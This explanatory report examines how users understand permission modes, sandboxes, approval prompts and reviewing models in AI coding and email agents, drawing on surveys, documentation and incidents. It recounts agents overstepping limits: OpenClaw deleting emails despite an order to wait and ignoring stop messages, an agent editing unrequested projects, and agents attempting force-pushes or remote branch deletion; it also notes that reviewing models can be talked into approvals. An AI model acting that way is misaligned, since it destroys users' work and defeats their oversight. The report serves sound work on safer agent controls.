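# Permission and control interfaces for AI agents: whether users understand them and use them correctly

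## What the controls govern and how users come to understand them

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, running commands or sending an email that a chatbot would only draft. Users therefore need ways to limit what the agent does, interrupt it, and undo its work when it goes wrong. The controls in current products include permission requests before an action, settings for how often those requests appear, lists of forbidden commands, stop buttons, and saved copies of earlier work. These controls protect a user only if the user knows what each one does, which one applies at the moment, and where its effect ends.

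Definitions of "agent" differ on borderline cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals that a user has specified. It treats autonomy as the amount a system does between one point of human involvement and the next. Of the 695 reported incidents the paper collects from two public databases, about two thirds occurred with systems that involved the user at each step. When something failed, what a person could know, see, stop or undo depended on how someone had set the system up as well as on the model, which is a reason to study the controls separately from the model. Because the databases contain only incidents that somebody reported, the collection cannot show how common any failure is.

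Much of the research on how people use these controls concerns coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which work directly on a programmer's files.

### One session, from request to push

Suppose a programmer maintains a web shop, and customers who enter two discount codes pay the wrong total. She asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent reads four files, edits one, and runs a command that tests whether the program still behaves as it should. The tests pass, and the agent pushes the change, copying it to a server where her colleagues get their code.

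The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model only produces text, so it cannot read or change files itself. When the next step requires an action, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, to do something such as read a file or run a command. The program carries out the request or refuses it, then returns the result to the model, which writes the next request. The bug fix took seven tool calls: four reads, an edit, a test run and a push.

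Most permission checks happen at the tool call, because by then the agent has made its request but the tool hasn't run yet. Other controls act earlier or later.

| Moment | In the bug-fix session | Controls that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The programmer has opened the project but not yet typed her request | A permission mode sets which kinds of action run without a question; standing rules allow, refuse or ask about a class of actions; a sandbox limits what any action can reach |
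| Before an action | The model has requested the push, and the program has not yet run it | A permission prompt puts the decision to the programmer; automatic review puts it to a model |
| During the run | The agent is partway through its edits | A stop button interrupts the work; a confirmation point makes the agent wait for approval before it goes on |
| Afterwards | The change is on her disk and on the server | A saved checkpoint returns files, the conversation or both to an earlier state; revocation withdraws a permission for the future |

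A checkpoint can restore the edited file to its state that morning, but it does not remove the pushed change from the server. A programmer who relies on undo to reverse the push has chosen the wrong control, because only controls that act before the push could have prevented it. The same holds for an agent that books travel, where comparing fares is like reading files and paying for the ticket is like pushing the change.

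Users differ in whether they oversee an agent before, during or after its work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 50.5% said they set limits in advance, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. In the same group, 40.2% said they sometimes let the agent run with little monitoring. Some respondents gave more than one of these answers. The figures are volunteers' reports of their own behavior and were not checked against logs.

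A control concept is a unit of behaviour that a user must understand in order to govern an agent, such as "mode", "rule" or "checkpoint". These concepts don't always match the controls on the screen one to one. Suppose the prompt for the push offers two answers, "yes" and "yes, and don't ask again this session". To choose between them, the programmer needs to understand two concepts: the permission prompt itself and approval scope, meaning what a "yes" covers. One concept can also appear in several places. A permission mode might appear as a word in the status line, an entry in a settings file and a keyboard shortcut. The number of buttons is therefore a poor guide to how much users must understand, or to whether the concepts are well designed.

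### Mental models and the two gulfs

A mental model is what a user believes about how a system works, and the user relies on it to predict what the system will do. In *Cognitive Engineering*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986) argued that people form such models of the things they deal with, and that the models guide behaviour even though they are incomplete and inaccurate. He distinguished the user's model from the design model, which is the designer's own idea of the system. Users form their model only from what he called the system image, which consists of the system's screens, labels, error messages and manuals, and they do not always read the manuals.

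Norman illustrated this problem with his own refrigerator. It had two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", which suggested that each set the temperature of its own compartment. Norman suspected that the machine had a single cooling unit and a single thermostat, so that one control adjusted the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. Turning either would then change both temperatures. The instructions also told the owner to allow 24 hours for the temperatures to settle. This delay made the wrong model hard to correct, because owners might no longer remember what they had turned by the time they could see the effect.

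Agent controls can interact in much the same way. When a command runs without a prompt, the current mode may allow all commands, a standing rule may allow this particular one, the programmer may have approved it earlier for the whole session, or a second model may have reviewed it and allowed it. These cases can look identical on the screen, but they support different predictions about whether the next command will trigger a prompt.

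Norman described two gulfs between a person's goals and a machine's workings. The gulf of execution is the gap between knowing what one wants and knowing what to do to get it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between seeing what the system displays and judging whether one got what one wanted. For agent controls, execution requires knowing which control to use, and evaluation requires knowing what state the system is in.

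He divided the crossing into seven approximate stages, which the bug-fix session can illustrate. The programmer's goal is that nothing reaches her colleagues before she has read it, so she forms an intention to keep the agent from pushing on its own. She must then specify an action, which could be a sentence in her request, a stricter mode, a rule against the push command or a sandbox without network access. These differ in how reliably they prevent a push and in what else they block. If she chooses the rule, she executes the action by typing it into a settings file. To cross back, she perceives that the rule is in the file, interprets it (does it also cover a push from inside a script?) and evaluates whether it achieves her goal.

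Users have trouble checking whether a prohibition works because the evidence that it works is that nothing happens. A misspelled rule against pushing code looks the same as a correct one until the agent tries to push.

### Slips and mistakes

Users can misuse a control through a slip or a mistake, and the remedies differ. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as performing an action that the person did not intend. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines slips similarly for computer users, as cases where the intention was proper but the result did not match it. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes mistakes as errors of conscious decision, where someone weighs the alternatives and deliberately chooses the wrong one. With agent controls, a mistake would usually come from a wrong belief about what a control does.

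For a slip, imagine that the programmer has approved nine test runs in a row by pressing Enter. The tenth prompt is for the push. She had meant to stop there and read the change, but her finger presses Enter as before. In the 1981 paper Norman called this kind of slip a capture error: a familiar sequence takes control from a similar, less practised one. His own example was driving home from the university when he had meant to turn off for the fish shop. The conditions for it certainly exist, since one of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. (Norman also counted mode errors as slips, that is, actions that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another.)

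Another of their interviewees gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed other projects as well. The user had granted the access they meant to grant, but seems to have mistakenly expected the request to confine the agent to that one project.

A designer can make the slip rarer by requiring different gestures for a push and a test run. This would not have helped the workspace owner, who would have made the new gesture because of the same mistaken belief. An extra "are you sure?" prompt has the same weakness. To address mistakes, the designer needs to change the system image so that the screen shows what a grant covers.

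Telling a slip from a mistake requires knowing what the person intended. Norman analysed only slips that the person or an observer had recorded right after the event, and for his own collection he tried to find out what the person had been thinking. A log of an agent session records that someone pressed "allow", but not whether they did so out of habit, because of a false belief or after deciding to accept the risk.

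### Why agents are harder to understand than other software

In Norman's seven stages, the same person forms an intention, chooses the actions and performs them. With an agent, the user supplies the goal, sets limits and watches, while the agent chooses and performs most of the actions. Norman also allowed for people who monitor an ongoing operation and have to diagnose events before they can respond. He mentioned "overautomation", in which the user becomes a passive observer who controls neither what operations take place nor how. An agent puts ordinary users in this position, and three properties of agents make it worse.

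An agent chooses its actions at run time, so nobody can show the programmer beforehand a complete list of what she is permitting. The designer of a word processor, by contrast, knows every command in the menu and can explain each. Norman thought that a specialised tool such as a spreadsheet lends itself to a clear conceptual model, but that providing one for a general-purpose system is complex, "perhaps undoable". A coding agent that can run any command is about as general as software gets. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner approved an action and then saw the agent do something different from what they had expected, and 62.6% of the survey's respondents had doubts about the actions that agents claimed to be taking.

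An agent can also respond to the same request with different tool calls from one run to the next. A language model usually draws each piece of its output from a range of probable continuations, and a different first step leads to different files, results and later steps. This follows from how the models work, but neither Salerno and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured how much runs differ in daily use. The variation matters because people build mental models by using things. Ten uneventful runs of an ordinary program are decent evidence about the eleventh, but an agent's eleventh run may include an action that none of the first ten did. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a long uneventful record as a safeguard, because people come to rely on the system over time and old permissions stay in place after the reasons for granting them are gone.

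Users also cannot see some of what agents do. An agent may pass parts of a task to subagents, which are further agents that work in parallel. One interviewee said of the subagents' activity and instructions that "honestly, you can't really perceive that". Wang and colleagues found 38 incidents in which users could not tell what the system was doing, had done or was about to do. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, to clean up a desktop, and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

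In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how agents behave, while almost half of the interviewees described a partial understanding or none. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey offered ready-made answers and people tend to overrate their own understanding. The confident answers may refer to what users can observe, since several interviewees felt sure about changes and logs but much less sure about how the agent decides what to do or when to request permission. Users also learned mostly by reviewing what the agent had already done; 73.9% of respondents review its changes by hand, and 67.0% check its reasoning trace or logs. Such reviews help users judge a finished bug fix, but they are much poorer preparation for a permission prompt, which requires users to predict what will happen.

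### Four questions about any control

To predict what a control will do, a user needs the answers to four questions.

- What does it act on? A permission prompt usually concerns one tool call, a sandbox everything that runs inside it, and a checkpoint the state that the software has stored.
- Who decides? It may be the user at that moment, the user last month by way of a rule, a second model, or an employer who set limits for the whole company.
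- How long does the decision last? Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, and Codex both distinguish a one-off approval from a choice that holds for a session or longer, as Salerno and colleagues note.
- What does it leave uncovered?

Suppose the programmer reads the discount fix, finds it correct, and answers the push prompt with "yes" for the rest of the session. Her answer allows all push commands until then, regardless of what the later pushes contain. She agreed after reading one small change, but the agent can now push a whole afternoon of changes without her reading them.

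## What an agent can do, may do, was told to do and was meant to do

When the programmer answered "yes" for the rest of the session, she permitted more than she wanted. People often say that an agent was "allowed" to do something, which can mean that it was able to do it, had permission to do it, was told to do it or was meant to do it.

Capability is what an agent's actions can reach once they run. A sandbox limits it on the user's own machine, and elsewhere it depends on the agent's credentials (its logins and keys). Permission covers the actions that the program around the model allows, either immediately or after someone approves them. Instruction is what the user wrote, and intention is what the user wanted, including anything they didn't write down.

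| | In the bug-fix session | Who or what enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (can) | The agent can edit the shop's files and push with the programmer's login | The operating system, and the server that checks the login | The folder or the login covers more than the task needs |
| Permission (may) | It may run tests without a question, but a push needs a yes | The program around the model, at each tool call | A yes or a rule covers more or less than the user believes |
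| Instruction (told) | "Fix the discount bug" | Usually nothing outside the model | The model misreads the words, loses them or gives other text more weight |
| Intention (meant) | One small fix, with nothing published unread | Only the user, by comparing the result with what she wanted | She leaves part of it unsaid, or notices the difference too late |

An agent's action takes effect only if the program permits it and the action can reach its target, so permission and capability limit what can happen. Within that limit, the user's instruction influences which actions the model requests. The model can infer what the user meant only from her words and other clues. To work out the worst an agent could do, a user should look at its sandbox, credentials and permissions, and ignore what she asked it to do.

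The enforced limits have gaps too. OpenAI's *Permissions*, part of the Codex documentation, warns that scripts written inside a sandbox may later run outside it. If the agent edits the script that builds the web shop and the programmer then runs it herself, it runs with her rights. Codex's sandbox settings also cover only commands on the user's machine, while browsers and connections to outside apps have their own controls. Permission rules have a different weakness. They usually match the text of a command, and a differently worded command may have the same effect.

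### Inside the folder, outside the task

The workspace owner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed found changes in projects that the request had not mentioned. The agent was able to make them, and nothing suggests that it bypassed a permission check. Whether it broke an instruction is less clear. A request to change one project doesn't explicitly forbid changes to others, although most people would understand that the others should be left alone. The edits were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the assigned task even though the agent's permissions allowed them.

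A similar edit could have been right. If the code that adds up discounts were in a shared library next to the web shop, fixing the bug would require editing a project that the programmer never mentioned. A rule about folders can't separate the useful edit from the unwanted one, because the difference is in their purpose.

She could start the agent in the web shop's folder only. An edit to the library would then be outside that folder and, with suitable settings, would trigger a permission prompt. She would have to answer one question, but she would make the decision herself, knowing what the edit is for.

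Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Software has to infer that intent from evidence such as the user's request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, counted actions outside the user's original request as overreach. This works in an experiment, where the researcher writes the request and decides in advance which actions belong to it. At work, requests usually leave out some of what the user wants.

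### Approved but blocked

Suppose the programmer has a standing rule that allows the command for installing software packages. The agent runs the command without asking for approval, but the installation fails because the sandbox has no network access. The rule worked as written. It let the command start but did not change what the command could reach.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic writes in the Claude Code documentation that in this mode "a rule approves the command, not its hosts". Hosts are the servers that a command contacts. Claude lists the hosts that a sandboxed command needs, and the second model reviews them together with the command. Approval lets that command contact those hosts, but does not extend to other commands.

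A programmer who thinks of permission as a single thing will probably conclude that her rule is broken. She may rewrite it, which won't help, or turn off the sandbox. Turning it off lets the installation succeed, but every later command also runs without the sandbox. An error message identifying the sandbox as the cause would point her to a narrower fix, which is to allow access to one host.

In Codex, "approve" can mean something else. Codex usually asks for approval because an action needs to go beyond the sandbox. Approving gives permission for that action and also makes it possible, by letting it go outside the sandbox. A user who switches from either product to the other could reasonably misunderstand what approving does.

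The server may also refuse an action that the user's software allowed. For example, a push can pass every check on the programmer's machine and still fail because her company protects the main copy of the code.

### "Confirm before acting"

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as open-source software that runs on the user's own computer, can manage an inbox and a calendar, and is meant to take the initiative. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her real inbox, which was much larger. She asked it to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

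The agent began deleting messages. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini where it was installed. She described the episode on X on 23 February and posted screenshots of her stop messages. The phrase "confirm before acting", which made the case famous, comes from that post and seems to be her shorthand for the longer instruction. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again. That promise had no more force than the instruction, because both were only text in a conversation.

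Almost everything known about the case comes from Yue's posts and screenshots. Fortune (2026) and Krebs on Security both quoted her. Other outlets summarised or rewrote TechCrunch's report, and according to AIChief's rewrite, TechCrunch could not independently verify what had happened. The evidence for the instruction, the deletions and the failed attempts to stop them is therefore Yue's own account and some screenshots, though she had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing story.

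The extent of the damage is less certain. TechBriefly reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the number in the hundreds, while Gizmodo wrote that it deleted her entire inbox. The lower figures are more specific and probably closer to the truth. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the messages were moved to the trash or archived. Mail in the trash can often be recovered, so it is not clear that any emails were permanently lost.

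Yue believes that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises TechCrunch's report, but this is an inference. In compaction, the software replaces older parts of a session with a summary when the session outgrows the amount of text the language model can take in at once. The summary can omit an instruction. If Yue is right, the agent lost the order to wait and may have fallen back on Yue's instructions for the test inbox.

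An instruction that Yue missed might also have contributed. Windows Central reports that she had deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and that she had not yet worked out what went wrong. Deciding between these explanations would require a record of the text the model was working from when the agent began deleting.

Compaction is at least a plausible cause, because Anthropic documents the same weakness in Claude Code. In auto mode, the reviewing model treats a sentence such as "don't push" as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the model finds that sentence by rereading the conversation, and compaction can remove it. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software stores separately. The documentation shows that such a loss can happen in a similar product, but not that it happened to Yue.

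The remedy is the same whichever explanation is right. The agent was able to delete mail, and by Yue's account no software check held the deletions for her approval, so her instruction was the only safeguard. Read-only access to the mailbox, or a program that held every delete request until she approved it, could have protected the messages even if the agent had lost the instruction completely. Yan draws much the same lesson from the case, that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

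The weeks with the test inbox could not have revealed this, since an agent looks the same whether it waits because the model is following a request or because software is holding its tool call. To tell the two apart, a user has to order the agent to delete a worthless message immediately and see whether a prompt still appears. If the agent deletes the message without a prompt, the earlier waiting depended on the model.

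404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". It also seems to have been a mistake rather than a slip, because she expected her words to do more than they could. Given her job, a lack of general knowledge about AI is unlikely to explain it. She would have needed to know whether anything in this particular installation, besides the model, would make the agent wait.

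### Codex's two settings

OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for capability and permission. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* defines the sandbox mode as what Codex can technically do when it runs commands, and the approval policy as when it must ask before acting.

Codex's sandbox mode has three common values: `read-only` lets Codex inspect files, `workspace-write` lets it edit files and run routine commands within the current workspace, and `danger-full-access` removes the restrictions. The approval policy also has three: Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set under `untrusted`, works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it under `on-request`, and doesn't ask under `never`.

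The bug-fix session has different outcomes under different pairs. The table assumes that network access is at its default, which is off unless the sandbox is removed, and that no rule makes an exception for the push.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Editing the discount code | Pushing it to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Codex asks | Codex asks |
| `read-only` | `never` | Fails without a question | Fails without a question |
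| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Runs | Codex asks |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | Runs | Fails without a question |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | Runs | Runs |

The policy `never` appears in three rows. In the `read-only` row the agent can change nothing, and in another it can publish code with nobody watching. Someone who takes "never ask" to mean "no limits" is right only about the last row, and someone who takes it to mean "never allow" is right only about the `read-only` row.

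For a folder under version control, where software keeps a history of changes, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`. For other folders it recommends `read-only`, presumably because bad edits are harder to reverse there. Even in `workspace-write`, Codex keeps the `.git` folder, which holds the history, read-only. Recording the discount fix in the history therefore also goes beyond the sandbox and triggers an approval prompt. That prompt will puzzle a user who thinks of the workspace as "the files it can change".

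The separation lets a user have the agent ask fewer questions without giving it more access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* argues that this gives a clearer basis for trust, because the user relies on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions. The separation also means that the sandbox setting governs most of the work. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed review (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). A user who judged her control by the prompts alone would see only about 7% of those actions.

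Neither setting represents what the user wrote or wanted. Even with `workspace-write` and `on-request`, the agent could have made the same unwanted edits in the practitioner's shared workspace without an approval prompt, as long as all the projects were inside that workspace.

An agent connected to a mailbox would also need safeguards beyond the sandbox. Codex requires approval before it calls a connected app's tool if the tool's own description marks it as destructive. This safeguard depends on the description being accurate, and Yan points out that no central authority checks whether such tools' descriptions cover all their effects.

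### What the second setting costs

Three sandbox modes and three approval policies make nine combinations, and a user has to know both the mode and the policy to predict what will happen. OpenAI has since added a reviewer setting that determines whether the user or a second model answers eligible requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that changing the reviewer doesn't change the sandbox mode or the approval policy. The distinction is sound, but it gives users a third setting to learn.

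The tool uses the word "permission" inconsistently, which makes the settings harder to learn. In the command-line version, `/permissions` switches between modes that combine the settings for approvals and for what commands can reach. "Permission profiles", a feature in beta testing, set only what commands can reach, so "permission" there refers to capability.

Profiles also don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If a user writes a profile that denies the agent access to her password files, but an old `sandbox_mode` line remains in any settings file that Codex loads, Codex normally uses the old setting and ignores her profile. She could fully understand the difference between sandbox and approval and still be wrong about whether the agent can access those files.

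A single control would be easier to learn. Codex once had one with three presets, according to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026). But such a control offers only the combinations of approval and access settings that its designer chose, and users can't tell whether switching presets changes when the agent asks for approval, what it can access, or both.

OpenAI now offers a short menu of modes that combine the separate settings. *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide, lists three components under the mode "Ask for approval": `workspace-write` for the sandbox, `on-request` for approvals and the user as reviewer. Most people can choose a mode by name, and anyone surprised by its behaviour can look up which component caused it.

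This arrangement seems better than a dial alone or two settings alone, because users have to learn the distinction only when they need it. However, OpenAI's documentation includes no test of whether people predict Codex's behaviour more accurately with it. The display would also need to be specific enough to correct a wrong belief. The owner of the shared workspace could not have learned from the words `workspace-write` which projects were exposed, but might have learned it from a list of folders. Codex provides such a list through a separate command, `/status`.

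## Approving an action or a plan

Under Codex's `on-request` policy, the agent must get the user's approval through a permission prompt before it takes an action outside the sandbox. Most agent products have such prompts. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production systems and found that 15 of them included approval during a run as of April 2026.

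### What a prompt contains

Anthropic's documentation shows a typical Claude Code prompt, which asks for permission to run tests. Below the title, "Bash command" (Bash is the program that runs typed commands), are a description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The user has up to four options: allow this run only; allow it and stop being asked about later commands that match `npm test *`; switch to auto mode, in which a second model makes later decisions; or refuse.

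Human reviewers see both the command and the agent's description of it. The command deserves more trust because it is what will run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model in auto mode never sees such descriptions, because the agent could use them to talk the model into a bad decision.

An agent's description of its action can also be wrong without being deliberately misleading. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip. The most frequent agent error they saw was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it took. For example, one agent listed a click on July 4th as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9th.

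Prompts also differ in what they put before the user for approval.

| Object | What the prompt can show | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| A file change | The exact lines that will go and the lines that will replace them | How the program will behave afterwards |
| A command | The text of the command | What it will do to files and servers |
| A plan | The agent's description of the steps | The individual actions, most of which the agent has not chosen yet |

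The programmer can read the change itself when she approves the edit to the discount code, but when she approves a command, she has to predict its effects from its text.

### A short command with a hidden effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses the command `python3 setup.py` to show how little a user may learn from an approval prompt. ("YOLO mode" is slang for running an agent with all approvals off.) The command runs whatever program is in the file `setup.py`. By convention, a file with this name builds or installs a package, so a programmer would expect the command to do that. But nothing enforces the convention, so the program could also copy her login keys, delete a folder, or download and run another program, and the prompt would look the same.

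Suppose the discount fix needs a small library, and the agent asks to run the library's `setup.py`. To make an informed decision, the programmer would have to read the file and any other files it uses, and find out who last changed it. Few people will do that for a two-word command that looks like a routine installation.

Conversely, a long command can obscure a small change. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex approval prompt for a command that replaces one word in one file. The agent had wrapped the replacement in a script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the change and then searches for the result. A user has to read the whole script to learn that it will change only one word.

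A description of the action's effect in the prompt would help, but software cannot in general work out what a program will do without running it. Salerno and colleagues suggest a more modest addition, a statement of whether and how the user can reverse the action. Their respondents already consider reversibility: 69.2% said they are less likely to let an agent delete files, and one interviewee who is cautious about deletions relies on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. For `setup.py`, however, an accurate label would often have to be "unknown".

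### What a "yes" permits later

The table shows what each of three possible answers to the `setup.py` prompt would approve, assuming the software checks later commands only by their text, as permission rules usually do.

| Answer | Later runs without a question | What may have changed by then |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | None | Nothing, since the next run brings a new prompt |
| "Yes, for this session" | Every run until the session ends | The agent may have rewritten `setup.py` |
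| "Always" | Every run, in later sessions too | A colleague or an update may have replaced the file, and the task may be a different one |

Even the narrowest answer permits everything the program does in that run. The other two apply to the command `python3 setup.py`, so they still hold if the file changes after the programmer reads it. If the agent can also edit files without a prompt, it can change the program and run it again without asking her.

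Users need to know how many kinds of action an answer covers, as well as how long it lasts. *Permission modes*, from the cloud data platform company Snowflake, describes three answers, "Allow once", "Allow for session" and "Always allow". "Always allow" ends the prompts for a whole tool on that machine. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the lasting answer to the test-run prompt covers commands that match `npm test *` and is saved in a settings file for that project. Someone who moves from Claude Code to Snowflake's agent could therefore permit much more with what feels like the same answer.

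The wording can also mislead users within a single product. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists the effect of "don't ask again" separately for each type of tool. According to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, an unofficial guide, the choice is saved in the project for shell commands but expires at the end of the session for file edits. If that is right, a programmer who chooses it for both may not realize that only the shell permission will carry over to the next session.

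"Always" also has exceptions. Some of Snowflake's tools prompt the user regardless of what they clicked before, and Anthropic documents that no allow rule approves deleting certain critical paths. These exceptions protect users, but a user who encounters one may conclude that the earlier click failed and choose a broader permission.

Users can easily underestimate how much a permission allows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allow any command that starts with `python`, as practically equivalent to allowing every shell command, since a Python program can do whatever the shell can. It also reports that 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips the prompts altogether.

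Each "always" answer widens what the agent may do, and few products let users narrow it again. Wang, Li and Tian call this scope creep. They found only two systems with any support for narrowing permissions, which seems a strict count, since a Claude Code user can delete a saved rule from the settings file, though she would have to remember that the rule exists.

Software can also misjudge the scope of an approval. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewing model had wrongly allowed, it found that in most cases the model had identified the danger but treated an earlier approval or a loosely worded request as consent. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change awaiting review. The agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, and the reviewing model treated the request as permission.

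### How people answer

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the permission questions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look at one part of the prompt, with 31.8% checking the file it names and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. Respondents could choose several answers, so the same person may read some requests and skim others.

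They also said they pay more attention to some requests than others. About three-quarters (76.6%) look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, while 56.1% would never give an agent administrator rights. These habits are sensible, but they depend on the user recognising what kind of request it is, which is difficult when a command such as `python3 setup.py` doesn't show whether it will write or delete anything.

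All of these figures are self-reported, and they aren't fully consistent. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Respondents also claimed a fuller understanding of agents than the interviewees did. Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

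This decline in scrutiny as prompts increase is called approval fatigue, and the interviews suggest several causes. One practitioner "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar permissions. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something that recurs without consequence. Another practitioner reads every request and finds it exhausting, and a third approves without much thought when a deadline is close. Making dangerous prompts look different might help the first practitioner and showing fewer prompts might help the second, but neither change would do much about deadline pressure.

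Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts. It comes from Anthropic's post introducing auto mode, which doesn't give the period, the number of users or the counting method. In August 2026 Anthropic put the share at 97%, again without a method, so the two numbers are weak evidence of a trend. An approval rate alone also can't show that people approve carelessly, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

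A study that Anthropic published with the newer figure is more informative because the right answer was known. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

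Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it announced at the same time that a model would take over most approvals by default. The testers were probably less careful than they would be on their own projects, where they would have more to lose. Anthropic also didn't state in the announcement whether it randomized how late the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the people who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

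But fatigue can explain only part of the failure. About 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, before many prompts could have worn them down. Halving the number of prompts would not have helped testers who didn't read the first few, or who read them without seeing the danger.

Zhong and colleagues looked for the same problem in 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from the issue pages where users report a program's faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. The way users reviewed actions was a contributing factor in 105 reports. Actions were approved automatically in 80, and the prompt did not tell the user enough in 31. Some reports belonged to both groups.

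In the larger group of cases, users saw no prompt, so these cases are only indirect evidence of fatigue. Zhong and colleagues argue that people switch the prompts off because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. That is plausible, but some users may have wanted an unattended agent from the start. The 31 cases are stronger evidence of fatigue because users did see a prompt, although someone who read it carefully could still have approved.

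### What the remedies for fatigue give up

Wang, Li and Tian find a drawback in every method that products use to reduce the number of approval prompts. "Always allow" silently extends what the agent may do. Automatic approval inside a sandbox keeps a firm boundary, but some legitimate work needs files or servers outside it. When a command fails for this reason, products often offer to rerun it without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues report that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off entirely.

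Wang, Li and Tian's preferred remedy is risk-adaptive approval, in which software estimates the risk of each action and asks the user only about the dangerous ones. They cite a research system that stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments while losing 2% of its usefulness. This approach doesn't guarantee that a person sees every sensitive action, because any action the software wrongly rates as harmless runs without approval.

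Wang, Li and Tian also write that no production system had adopted the idea, but that depends on how narrowly one defines it. Claude Code's auto mode, which has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026, also sorts actions by risk. It usually blocks a risky action and leaves the agent to look for another way, whereas Wang, Li and Tian would have the software ask the user.

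### What approving a plan settles

An agent can also ask for approval of its whole plan once, before it starts. For the discount bug, it might propose to find the code that computes totals, change how two discount codes combine, run the tests and publish the fix. Reading the plan takes less time than answering seven prompts, and it lets the programmer catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. She may notice that the plan would reject a second discount code when the shop wants to accept it.

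A plan settles the approach but leaves most of the actions open. "Run the tests" doesn't specify what the agent may install to make the tests run, so the agent could run `python3 setup.py` even though the plan doesn't mention it. A plan also doesn't usually cover what happens when a step fails. In an incident that Anthropic recorded internally, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete the ones on the server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. A plan with the step "clean up old branches" wouldn't have specified which copies to delete either, and the user would probably have approved it.

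Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Unless software converts the steps into permissions, the plan is just another instruction that the model may fail to follow. In some products, approving the plan also changes the permission mode, so later actions run without the prompts the user was expecting.

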